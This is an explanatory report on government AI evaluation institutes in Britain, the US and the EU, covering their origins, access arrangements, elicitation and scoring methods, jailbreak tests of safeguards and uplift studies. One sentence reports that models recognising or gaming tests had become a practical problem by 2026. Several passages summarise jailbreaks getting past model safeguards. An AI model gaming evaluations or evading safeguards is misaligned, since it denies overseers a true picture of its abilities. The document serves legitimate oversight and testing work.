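# Government units that evaluate AI models, and how they work with developers

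## What a government evaluation unit is, and how the first ones began (2023 to early 2024)

A government evaluation unit is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, or pays outside specialists to do it. Britain opened the first in November 2023. The United States announced its own in the same week, and the European Commission followed in January 2024 with the AI Office, whose AI Safety unit now does the technical work on risk. The three deal with much the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and want to know much the same things. The British and American units test by agreement, so a company can refuse, while the Commission has had legal powers to demand access since August 2026.

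### Models, tests and access

A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The term "general-purpose AI model" comes from the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In 2023, British officials preferred the term "frontier AI" for the most advanced AI, though they conceded that the label was contested.

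The AI Act also covers systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), providers have extra duties if a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing power and may pose such risks. They must manage the risks, monitor serious incidents and evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it.

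The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British unit, defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties. In practice, testers mostly measure the most a model can do, for instance to help a novice with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, and how well the developer's safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) prevent misuse. A model that lacks a dangerous ability and one that has it behind good safeguards can look identical from outside, because neither gives the harmful answer, so abilities and safeguards need separate tests.

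What a tester can learn about a model depends heavily on the access the developer gives. At the lowest level, the tester types queries into the product as any customer would. This shows how the released product behaves, but a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. At the next level, the developer supplies a version without safeguards, so the tester can measure the underlying ability. Above that is access to the model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. A tester who holds the weights can run the model on government machines, retrain it and examine its inner workings without the company seeing the questions, but must also protect the weights from theft. The highest level is access to the developer's internal records, such as what went into the training data and what its own tests found,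 and to the staff who can explain them.

Lower levels of access leave gaps in what evaluators can establish. *Safety first?*, a study by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with evaluators. It granted that shallow access permits some evaluation of behaviour, but questioned whether the results are reliable or hold outside the test. It also argued that evaluators who don't know what is in the training data will find it very hard to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities that nobody foresaw.

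### Why governments wanted testers of their own

Before these units existed, the companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. A few external groups, private or non-profit, also did some testing, METR among them. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, objected that the companies were "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models fastest. Emran Mian, a senior official at the science and technology department, used the same phrase before the Commons committee, though he thought companies should keep testing too.

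The department's founding paper gave the case in more detail. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Somebody ought to provide evaluations that were answerable to the public and independent of commercial pressure. And some tests only a state can run, because they need secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, the tester has to know what does work, and governments do not share that with software companies. (Even the question may be sensitive, which is one reason why a government tester may not want to send it to a developer's servers. The department listed secure ways of prompting models with sensitive data among the tools that the new institute might build.)

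Another motive, which fitted awkwardly with the others, was to avoid a "rush to regulate". Sunak asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and he presented the ability to test models as Britain's answer. This can be read as gathering evidence before legislating or as delaying legislation. The British testing unit started work without a statutory basis. After the King's Speech of November 2023, a House of Commons committee asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether an AI bill was coming that session. She said no and pointed to the money going into AI safety and to the testing agreement with developers.

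Officials wanted a working test before the models of 2024 arrived. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told a House of Commons committee that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected the 2024 models to have had 10 to 100 times that investment.

### From taskforce to institute

Britain already had a team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had launched in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. It had £100 million, a research group inside the department and a pledge of "priority access" to models from leading companies. On 2 November 2023 ministers made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), and kept Ian Hogarth as chair.

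The new institute kept the taskforce's evaluations and safety research, and took on the new job of passing information between companies, governments and academics. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed in the department as policy functions. Different people were therefore responsible for testing models and for promoting them, although both groups answered to the same minister. The department wrote that the institute would inform regulation but was "not a regulator" and would not set the rules.

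The institute's funding was more secure than that of most new public bodies. The department promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. By February 2024, the institute had about two dozen researchers.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The institute's launch coincided with the first AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. The agreement on testing came out of a smaller session on the second day. The participants were ten countries (not including China), the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

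Sunak described the result in strong terms. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release, and he welcomed the companies' decision to deepen Britain's "privileged access". Clifford told the Commons committee that the developers had agreed to work with governments, national security bodies among them, on pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks. (Pre-deployment means before the developer releases the model to the public.)

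The written text is weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, in which the host summarises the participants' views. Participants "recognised" the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that those models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, that developers have a responsibility to test, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that external evaluations happen. They also expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The statement does not commit any company to providing a particular model by a particular date with a particular level of access, and it sets no consequences for failing to do so.

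The text also ties governments' role in external evaluation to models "developed within their countries", a condition that got little attention. Read literally, this gives the United States the primary role in evaluating OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and treats Britain as one of the countries where they will be used. Under the statement, such countries keep the right to protect their own citizens and can expect governments to share test results with them where they can do so safely. Britain's claim to test American models before release rested on the companies' separate promises to give it access, and on goodwill.

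### A unit in Washington and an office in Brussels

The Biden administration also began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and eight more made in September. The commitments covered internal and external red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and sharing information about dangerous capabilities. On 30 October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of models above a threshold of training compute to test them and report to the government. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency authority over industry.

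Within days the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST produces measurement methods, test procedures and guidelines, which industry mostly follows voluntarily. It doesn't license products or order companies to hand them over. The executive order required developers to report, but it gave US AISI no right to examine their models. In April 2024 the American and British institutes announced a programme of joint work that was to include at least one joint test of a publicly available model.

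The European Union, by contrast, started with a law and set up an evaluation body to support it. Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Before the Act was formally adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office within the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. The decision took effect on 21 February, "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations could start. The Office's tasks included developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, especially very large ones with systemic risks, monitoring for unforeseen risks, and investigating possible infringements, including by carrying out evaluations.

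That decision gave the Office tasks but no power over companies. That power had to come from the Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026. The same decision also requires the Office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the Union's competitiveness, promotional work that the UK government had kept out of its institute. The Office therefore employs both safety staff and staff who promote the technology.

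### Three kinds of body

By the spring of 2024, then, there were three quite different institutions with overlapping purposes.

UK AISI tests AI models but has no legal powers. It can ask for a model, test what it receives, report its findings to the developer and ministers, and publish some of them. It can call on the defence and intelligence services for expertise. If a developer declines, or releases the model before the tests are over, the institute cannot impose a penalty.

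US AISI was part of NIST, a standards body. It too could test models by agreement with developers, but NIST's particular strength is in measurement methods. If its way of measuring a risk becomes the usual one, it also shapes tests that others run. The 2023 reporting duty rested on an executive order, which a later president could easily withdraw.

The AI Office is part of a regulator and has a technical unit. Under the AI Act, the Office can evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page.

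Legal strength alone is not enough to rank these. A company may show a voluntary tester things that it would never volunteer to a regulator, since whatever a regulator learns can become evidence against the company. But a tester that depends on companies' goodwill has reasons not to annoy them. The Ada Lovelace Institute heard from many evaluators that current practice suited companies' interests better than those of the public or regulators, and it counted this among the limits of the voluntary regime. In early 2024 there was hardly any experience to show which effect was stronger.

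### Why the British institute would not call a model safe

The British department said on the first day that the institute's evaluations were not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for deployment. The institute did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and it would not be responsible for release decisions.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated this in February, in a statement on its approach, and gave reasons. It said that safety testing was a new science with almost no agreed standards of best practice. Its tests were not comprehensive, since they covered only chosen areas, which were chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attack, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. It gave developers feedback but did not guarantee that the feedback was accurate. It described itself as "a secondary check" and a supplementary layer of oversight.

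The first of these reasons stems from an asymmetry in every test of this kind. A tester who gets a model to produce a working attack has shown that the model can do it, but a tester who fails can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or whether a cleverer prompt, better tools or more computing power would have brought it out. Specialists call the effort to bring out a model's abilities elicitation, and no one knows in general when they have done enough of it. The department acknowledged in its paper that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities and that evaluators might underestimate them.

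The institute's early work also gave it little reason to trust safeguards. With Faculty, a London AI company, it tried to get past the protections on several language models. Basic prompting broke them immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and could be used by people with fairly low skill, and in some cases the safeguards never triggered at all. Separately, researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a set of models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. These were small studies, and answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work. But with abilities improving that quickly, a clean result for one model would be poor evidence about its successor.

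A model can also change after it is tested. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on models larger than GPT-4 unless legislation provides safeguards, welcomed the Bletchley agreement as a step in the right direction but thought it dangerous to rely on pre-deployment testing alone. It argued that users can add or discover capabilities after the original training, by training the model further or running it in new ways. A model can leak, as Meta's LLaMA had. It may be dangerous inside the laboratory, before its developer considers releasing it. Other developers may never submit their models for testing. The first point is a direct argument against certifying a model. The others concern how much any test before release could achieve, whatever the tester calls the result.

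The government probably also wanted to avoid sharing the blame if a model it had certified as safe turned out not to be. The language about warranties reads as though a lawyer had reviewed it.

The refusal had a price. If no result counts as a failure, nothing follows automatically from a bad one, and developers noticed.

### The first months of the promise

In early February 2024 the institute reported that pre-deployment testing was under way, according to a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). At about the same time the Financial Times reported that the companies were growing impatient. According to China Daily's account of that story, the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Unnamed sources close to the companies urged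 the institute to work faster and pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of the tests.

The institute admitted that it could not test every released model. It would choose models by estimated risk, using training compute and expected breadth of access as rough guides. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, warned in The Guardian of a backlog if the government tried to test everything, and thought the institute should set standards for others to test against. Faculty was a contractor to the institute and stood to gain work from such standards, but the institute's staffing supported his concern, since it had two dozen researchers to cover ten companies.

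In spring 2024 the concern shifted to whether developers were giving the institute access to their models. On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, asked Donelan in Parliament whether the institute had had access to the new models then nearing release, as agreed at Bletchley, and whether developers had made the changes it asked for. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records her reply that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the agreement. She said she could not name the models because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". She added that the government expected developers to act on any risks the institute found, and was committed to holding them to account. She did not explain how it would do this, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without a law.

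Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-release access to a model, Gemini, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. This is consistent with the minister's account, since access to one model from one company would be enough to make both true. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) shows that the institute's first results, published in May, covered five models that were already public, so they don't show which companies had given pre-release access.

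The committee took up the report at the end of May. Its members praised the institute's researchers but were concerned by suggestions that the institute could not access unreleased models, which "if true" would undermine its mission. They asked the government to say which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, what changes developers had made or refused to make, and which developers had denied access. Denying access, they wrote, would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. They were right to write "if true" and "reported", because they had only a single press report, which the government would neither confirm nor deny, and the published text of the agreement contains no promise specific enough for a company to break. Sunak's account of the agreement did contain such a promise, and because the companies let that account stand, they have little reason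 to complain about being held to it.

The UK AI Safety Institute was in an awkward position, because ministers had founded it in the name of public accountability but much of its work was secret. It kept its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for the tests, and the names of the models confidential for commercial reasons. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a minister told the Lords that the institute reported to the Secretary of State and would publish findings where appropriate. Totals were later made public. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that officials counted an OpenAI model among the 16, and that they expected promised legislation to make it easier to bring in more companies. But such a total does not separate models that the institute saw before release from models that anyone could use. In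 January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

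## How a model is tested before release: the first government tests (2024)

The British institute would not say which unreleased models it had tested, but it was fairly open about its methods. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a long post from autumn 2024, describes the choices a tester has to make. The institute also published results that year, first alone and then with its American counterpart, and these give some idea of how much such a test can show.

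### From a worry to a task

The tester starts with a risk, such as cyber-attack, and turns it into a scenario specific enough to test. Whether a model "could help hackers" depends on which hackers, what they can already do and what usually stops them. In one possible scenario, someone who can write simple scripts but has never broken into a computer has a week, an internet connection and a chatbot to get from a company's public website to its customer records. The tester then asks where this person would get stuck. They might not notice the flaw in the website, or they might notice it but be unable to write the code to exploit it. A model's help matters most at those points, so the tester measures how well the model can do those steps.

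AISI called this risk modelling, and thought that nobody could judge risk from test results without it. It said risk modelling is hard because a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the bad ones, because much of the danger depends on things outside the model, and because a detailed scenario often needs secret information about particular attackers and methods.

Ideally the scenario also leads to a threshold, a level of ability that should trigger some action once a model reaches it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments had a role in setting such thresholds. The institute hoped eventually to attach a set of tests to each threshold and specify in advance which results would count as crossing it. The tests published in 2024 compared models with each other and with people, but did not set thresholds.

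Next the tester builds harmless tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, because a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent must not produce one. An expert in the field then has to check that the harmless version is hard in the same way as the harmful one. The tasks also have to cover the whole scenario. The institute had found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a poor score in one area did not mean the model would do poorly in the others. If the scenario concerns a novice, the prompts should read as a novice would write them. The institute suggested taking them from recorded conversations between real beginners and AI systems.

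Testers also need to consider difficulty, because if every model scores zero on a task, they get no warning before one succeeds. They can address this by giving partial credit or breaking a long task into milestones. In the website example, a model that finds the flaw but cannot exploit it might get a third of the points, and testers could check the following year whether scores were gradually rising.

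### Getting the most out of the model

The same model can look weak or capable depending on how testers set it up. The institute's testers used several methods to draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. They reworded prompts, added documents or examples, and adjusted settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model varies its output. They could also train the model further on the subject of the test (fine-tuning) or look for ways past its safeguards. They built scaffolding, which is software that lets the model run commands, read files or search the web, returns the results to it, and prompts it to continue.

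The tester also limits each run to a set number of commands, length of time or number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). If the tester stops a run after 30 commands, a model that would have succeeded on the 40th gets the same score of zero as a model that could not begin the task.

A model may fail a test because of the set-up, so its score is usually a lower bound on its ability. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come close to the most that a well-motivated actor could get from a model. This is a problem for a body meant to warn ministers, because a determined attacker has months to improve the prompts and tools, while a tester working before a release may have days.

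Errors in testing can also inflate a model's score. The questions may have appeared in its training data, or it may find the answers online if it has internet access during the test. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the score will overstate the model's ability. To avoid this, the institute used separate tasks for elicitation and final measurement, a standard precaution in machine learning. It also foresaw that people might manipulate systems to fail particular tests, and by 2026 models that recognised or gamed a test had become a practical problem.

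Elicitation also complicates comparisons between models. If a team has spent three months learning how to prompt last year's model and has three days with the new one, its tests could show a small gain when the real gain is large. The institute regarded how much effort to spend on each model as an open question. It has no obvious answer, since equal effort makes for a fair comparison but may miss what a particular model does best.

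Access to a model was short, so the institute did as much work as possible before it arrived. Staff wrote down the background, tasks, scoring rules, comparisons and the format of the results. Research directors and outside advisers reviewed all of this, along with a draft of the report, before anyone connected the model. This practice, called preregistration, also stops researchers from looking at the data first and then choosing the analysis that gives the most interesting answer. Only the exact prompts and settings remained open, since nobody can fix those without trying the model.

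### One try or ten

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times, and can report the outcome in two ways. Success on one try, often written pass@1, is the share of single runs that succeed. Success within *k* tries, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If a single run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent of each other, then

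pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose two models attempt the same ten tasks. Model A always solves two of them and never solves the other eight, while model B has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any try. Both score 20% on single tries. With ten tries at each task, model A still scores 20%, but model B's chance of solving each task rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so it can be expected to solve nearly nine of the ten. A report that gave only the single-try score would not show this difference.

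In a real test nobody knows *p*, so the tester runs a task *n* times, counts *c* successes, and estimates pass@k as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the chance that *k* runs drawn at random from the *n* include at least one success. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate for five tries is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

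By the same arithmetic, a model that succeeds at a task one time in four will fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do the task at all.

The better measure depends on the scenario. An attacker who can retry unnoticed and tell at once when an attempt has worked needs only one success, so pass@k better reflects the risk. The success rate on a single attempt is the better measure if a failed attempt sets off an alarm, or if the user has ten plausible laboratory protocols and cannot tell which one is right.

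### Grading and comparing

Some tasks are easy to grade. For cyber tests, AISI relied heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, somewhere in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. The grader only has to check whether the model returned the right text. Multiple-choice questions are almost as easy to mark, but AISI found open questions more revealing, and marking those takes judgement. An expert writes a rubric that lists what a right or partly right answer must contain, and a second language model applies it to thousands of answers. AISI calibrated these automatic graders against marks from human experts. This partly addresses whether the graders are reliable, but NIST still counts the validation of "LLM-as-a-judge" among the open questions in measuring AI.

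A score of 40% means little without a comparison. The institute periodically ran its tests on public models to have a reference for each new one. It also compared models with experts or non-experts, depending on whom the scenario was about. Human baselines are expensive, and evaluators have to decide how long to give participants, whether to let them use the internet, whether to pay them for correct answers, and how to detect when they stop trying. A careless baseline makes the model look better than it is. NIST observes that many evaluations have no relevant baseline, and that some published results omit even error bars.

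The institute built much of this routine into software called Inspect, and in May 2024 it released the code for anyone to use. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks with correct answers or marking criteria, a procedure for putting the tasks to a model, and a scorer. The procedure can be a single question, a long conversation or a full agent with tools, and the tester can swap one model for another without rewriting the rest. A badly chosen task still gives a misleading score, but when two teams get different results for the same model, a shared framework lets them check whether they ran the same test. Inspect also meant that the institute's British and foreign partners no longer had to build their own testing software from scratch.

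### Questions, agents, experts and safeguards

Question sets are the cheapest tests, and a tester can run thousands of questions across many subjects in a day or so. They show what a model knows and whether it can explain or troubleshoot, but not whether a person could use the answers. AISI accepted that automated tests do not mirror real use and thought nobody should make strong claims based on them alone.

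In January 2026 the NIST unit, by then called CAISI, turned this sort of caution into draft guidance on automated tests and released it for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making such results valid and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". Under the draft, testers define what they want to know before they choose a benchmark, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The draft says automated benchmarks work best where tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well where the answer is subjective or a person is part of the process. This last limit matters for tests of misuse, which nearly always involves a person.

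In agent tasks, the model gets tools, a goal and a budget, and works through many steps. Breaking into a test system is much closer to the actual harm than describing how to do it. But the results depend heavily on the scaffolding, and the test system is usually simpler than a real one, with no defenders watching. The AI Safety Institute was undecided between narrow tasks, which are easy to score and repeat, and larger, more realistic ones. In May 2024 it reported that its own agents ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of general AI assistants. It expected agents to change the problem from models that supply sensitive knowledge to models that carry out parts of an attack.

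In expert red-teaming, a specialist tests the model for hours or days. The specialist may follow a scenario with set steps, such as those of a particular crime, and ask for help with each, or may start with only a broad goal (the institute's example was "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. A good expert will notice things that no rubric anticipated, such as a correct answer that omits the one essential detail. But coverage is narrow. The institute usually tested each scenario only once, so the result depends on one person's skill and one sample of the model's behaviour.

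In safeguard tests, testers try to get forbidden help from the model as the public will receive it. They make harmful requests plainly, then repeat them with jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks meant to get past the refusals. As with tests of abilities, a week without finding a working jailbreak doesn't rule one out. The results also depend on which layers of protection the developer has switched on. These include refusals trained into the model and separate filters that read the conversation, so a tester who attacks the model without its filters isn't testing the version the public will use.

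Uplift studies measure how much better people do with a model's help than without it. They come closest to answering the actual question, but they are the most expensive tests and have their own difficulties, discussed at the end of this section.

As a pilot, the institute arranged these methods in three tiers. The first consisted of automated tests, which could finish within a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these showed signs that the model was notably more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area, the second tier added manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert probing, which took another week or two. Large jumps in capability or worrying findings led to a third tier of full red-teaming and possibly an uplift study, which could take several weeks. A model that raised concern at every stage could therefore need well over a month of testing.

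The scheme is sensible, but it depends on the automated questions, which take the least effort to run, being sensitive enough to trigger the other tests. If they miss an ability that only better elicitation would reveal, nobody goes on to do that elicitation. AISI recognised this and said that how far results in one tier could stand in for those in the next was a key open question.

### Five public models, May 2024

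The institute's first published results came from an April 2024 exercise that tested five publicly available large language models to establish a baseline. It had already tested an unreleased model, as the Chancellor mentioned in the spring Budget, but had not published those results. The institute identified the five models by colour instead of name, which protected the companies but meant that the results could not help anyone choose between products.

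In chemistry and biology, the testers used more than 600 private questions written by experts. The most striking result was that several models answered at about the level of people with doctoral training. However, the questions tested knowledge, and written questions cannot test most of what doctoral training involves.

The cyber results were more modest. Several models could solve simple capture-the-flag challenges set at secondary-school level but struggled with university-level ones. When tested as agents, two models completed short tasks such as simple software problems, but none could plan and carry out the longer sequences of actions that harder tasks needed.

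All five models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when no one seriously tried to get round their safeguards. When the institute used attacks it had designed itself and tried each question five times, every model complied at least once on almost every question. Success within *k* tries is the right measure here because a user whose request fails can send it again.

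The AI Safety Institute summarised these findings cautiously, saying that in some areas the models offered knowledge that people could use for good or harm, and in others they struggled. The results on the models' abilities quickly became out of date. By 2026 the best models were attacking whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, in tests that none of the five earlier models could have made any progress on.

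### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes tested two models together before release, under agreements that both developers had signed with US AISI in August. The first was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released on 22 October. The institutes published their findings on 19 November. The second was OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released it on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. In both cases the testers had access for a limited time and gave the developer their findings before the release.

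The two institutes divided the subjects and ran separate tests with their own tasks, mostly without repeating each other's work, so "joint" is slightly misleading. The tests of Claude covered biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1.

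US AISI tested the upgraded Claude on 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Claude solved 32.5%, compared with 35% for the best reference model. UK AISI used its own challenges, graded by difficulty. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, Claude solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best of the other models.

Claude did better at software. US AISI gave it a public set of tasks in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model, scored so that 0% means no improvement and 100% matches the best human result. Claude averaged 57%, and the best reference model 48%. On UK AISI's private tests, Claude scored about the same as the best reference model in software engineering (66% against 64%) and clearly higher in general reasoning (47% against 35%). In biology, US AISI tested Claude on practical research questions with and without bioinformatics software. It scored higher with the software,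 so the result depended partly on how the test was set up.

Publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, as they had in the May tests. This time the developer was about to release the model, and it went ahead with the release.

The o1 exercise covered three subjects, omitting safeguards, and added both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the reference models. o1 solved 45% of US AISI's 40 cyber challenges, compared with 35% for the best reference model. It solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. o1 did not beat the best reference model on UK AISI's own cyber challenges, and roughly matched it in machine-learning development.

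With 40 challenges, each one is worth 2.5 points. Claude's 2.5-point deficit against o1-preview was a single challenge, 13 solved against 14, and means nothing. o1 solved 18 challenges, including all 14 that o1-preview solved, so the four differences between them all favor o1. If the two models were equally good and each difference were a coin toss, all four would still favor the same model one time in eight, so the result suggests that o1 is better but falls well short of proof.

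Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes a statistical paper from NIST that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar questions. On the 40 challenges used in the test, o1 was better, apart from the randomness between runs. But the concern about attacks extends beyond those challenges, and as an estimate of performance on similar ones, a score of 35% on 40 has a margin of about 15 points either way. NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate both how hard each question is and how able each AI system is. If the analyst specifies them correctly, these statistical models can give a more exact account of the uncertainty.

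The institutes described their findings as preliminary because time and resources were limited, and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement that a model was safe or fit for release. The comparisons were meant to show relative progress. The reports support a modest but, in late 2024, useful conclusion that both models were close to the best of their contemporaries and ahead in a few areas. Neither exercise included a published uplift study, which could have shown whether either model would have helped a real attacker.

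### What the testers wanted from developers

By then the institute had enough experience to list what it lacked. It first wanted a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer had trained to be helpful without training it to refuse, alongside the public version. Testers also wanted to switch the other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model.

The testers also wanted to talk, before and during the test, with the people at the company who knew the model best. Those people know which prompts work and what their own tests found, and they can often tell within minutes that an outsider has set something up badly. Relying on the developer's advice on elicitation makes a tester somewhat less independent, because the tester may also miss what the developer missed. But a tester who has only a few days and works everything out alone will probably underestimate the model.

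AISI and the developers both had information to protect. AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its questions, since a company that kept them could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. To protect the developers' information, AISI split its staff into groups that could see only what they needed. It also used code names for each major company and each pre-release test, so that a stray message would not reveal which model was coming.

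Time was the hardest thing for testers to get. A developer finishes a model shortly before it wants to sell it, and may still change it after the test. The institute considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the final model, but nobody had defined "similar enough". Even a small amount of late training can change how a model refuses requests, so tests on a proxy are probably more reliable for abilities than for safeguards.

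The institute also accepted much of PauseAI's criticism of testing only before release. It wrote that it would be better to test a model repeatedly during its life, including when the model surpassed the previous best during training, when the developer added a tool such as web search, and when outsiders found a new way to draw out abilities. Outsiders can find such a method even if the developer has not changed the model for a year. Repeated testing would also greatly increase the work, and the institute had just explained how hard it was to finish one test in time.

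### Measuring uplift in people

Uplift studies remained the least settled part of the method. On 24 November 2026 the American unit, by then called CAISSI, opened an initial public draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), to public comment for 90 days. ("SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's website now lists among its topics.) The American guidance on automated benchmarks had come out ten months earlier. That order makes sense, because a study with human participants can go wrong in many more ways.

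The basic design is similar to a medical trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble those in the threat scenario and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Everyone attempts the same harmless substitute for a dangerous task, and graders mark the results without knowing who was in which group. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Random assignment is essential because, if people could choose their group, the keener and more technical ones would probably choose the model, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's effect.

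Sample size is the first obstacle. Suppose 30% of the people without the model complete the task and 42% of those with it do. With 50 people in each group, the 12-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to an uplift of 31 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12-point effect, the researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group. Such a study would be a very large undertaking if the scenario calls for trained biologists and the task takes several weeks in a laboratory.

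The comparison group, which is meant to use the internet without AI, is also harder to define than it was in 2023, because search engines now put AI answers above the results and participants have chatbots on their phones. If people in the comparison group use these tools, the measured uplift shrinks even though the model is as helpful as before. Participants also know whether they have the model, and may try harder or give up sooner as a result. Some have never learned to use a chatbot well, so a study of beginners partly measures how good they are at asking. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the result is an average over two versions of the model.

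Despite the name, some "uplift" studies have found that people did no better with a model than without one. A small average improvement can also hide a serious risk. If a model gives five people in a hundred everything they lacked to build a mass-casualty weapon and does nothing for the other 95, the average is small even though those five are the whole concern.

AISI wanted such studies mainly to calibrate the cheaper tests, and did not expect to run them for every model or every danger. Once a study has shown how much a model with a certain score on the question set helps people, testers can track that score on later models. This works as long as people keep using models in the same way. A study of novices who ask a chatbot for advice may reveal very little about novices who hand the whole task to an agent, in which case researchers have to recruit participants again.

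## What the testing agreements with developers provide (2024 to 2026)

The British institute needed the companies' consent to get the access it wanted for its tests. The American unit began putting such consent into written agreements in August 2024, but the press releases announcing them leave out many of the terms.

### The American memoranda

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding, so a company could back out without breaking the law.

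According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for US AISI to receive access to major new models before and after their release. The unit and the companies would also do joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. US AISI planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. A framework for receiving access is weaker than a duty to provide it, and the announcement did not specify a number of days or define a "major" model. The agreements were still firmer than the Bletchley statement, which had not committed any particular company to working with a particular tester.

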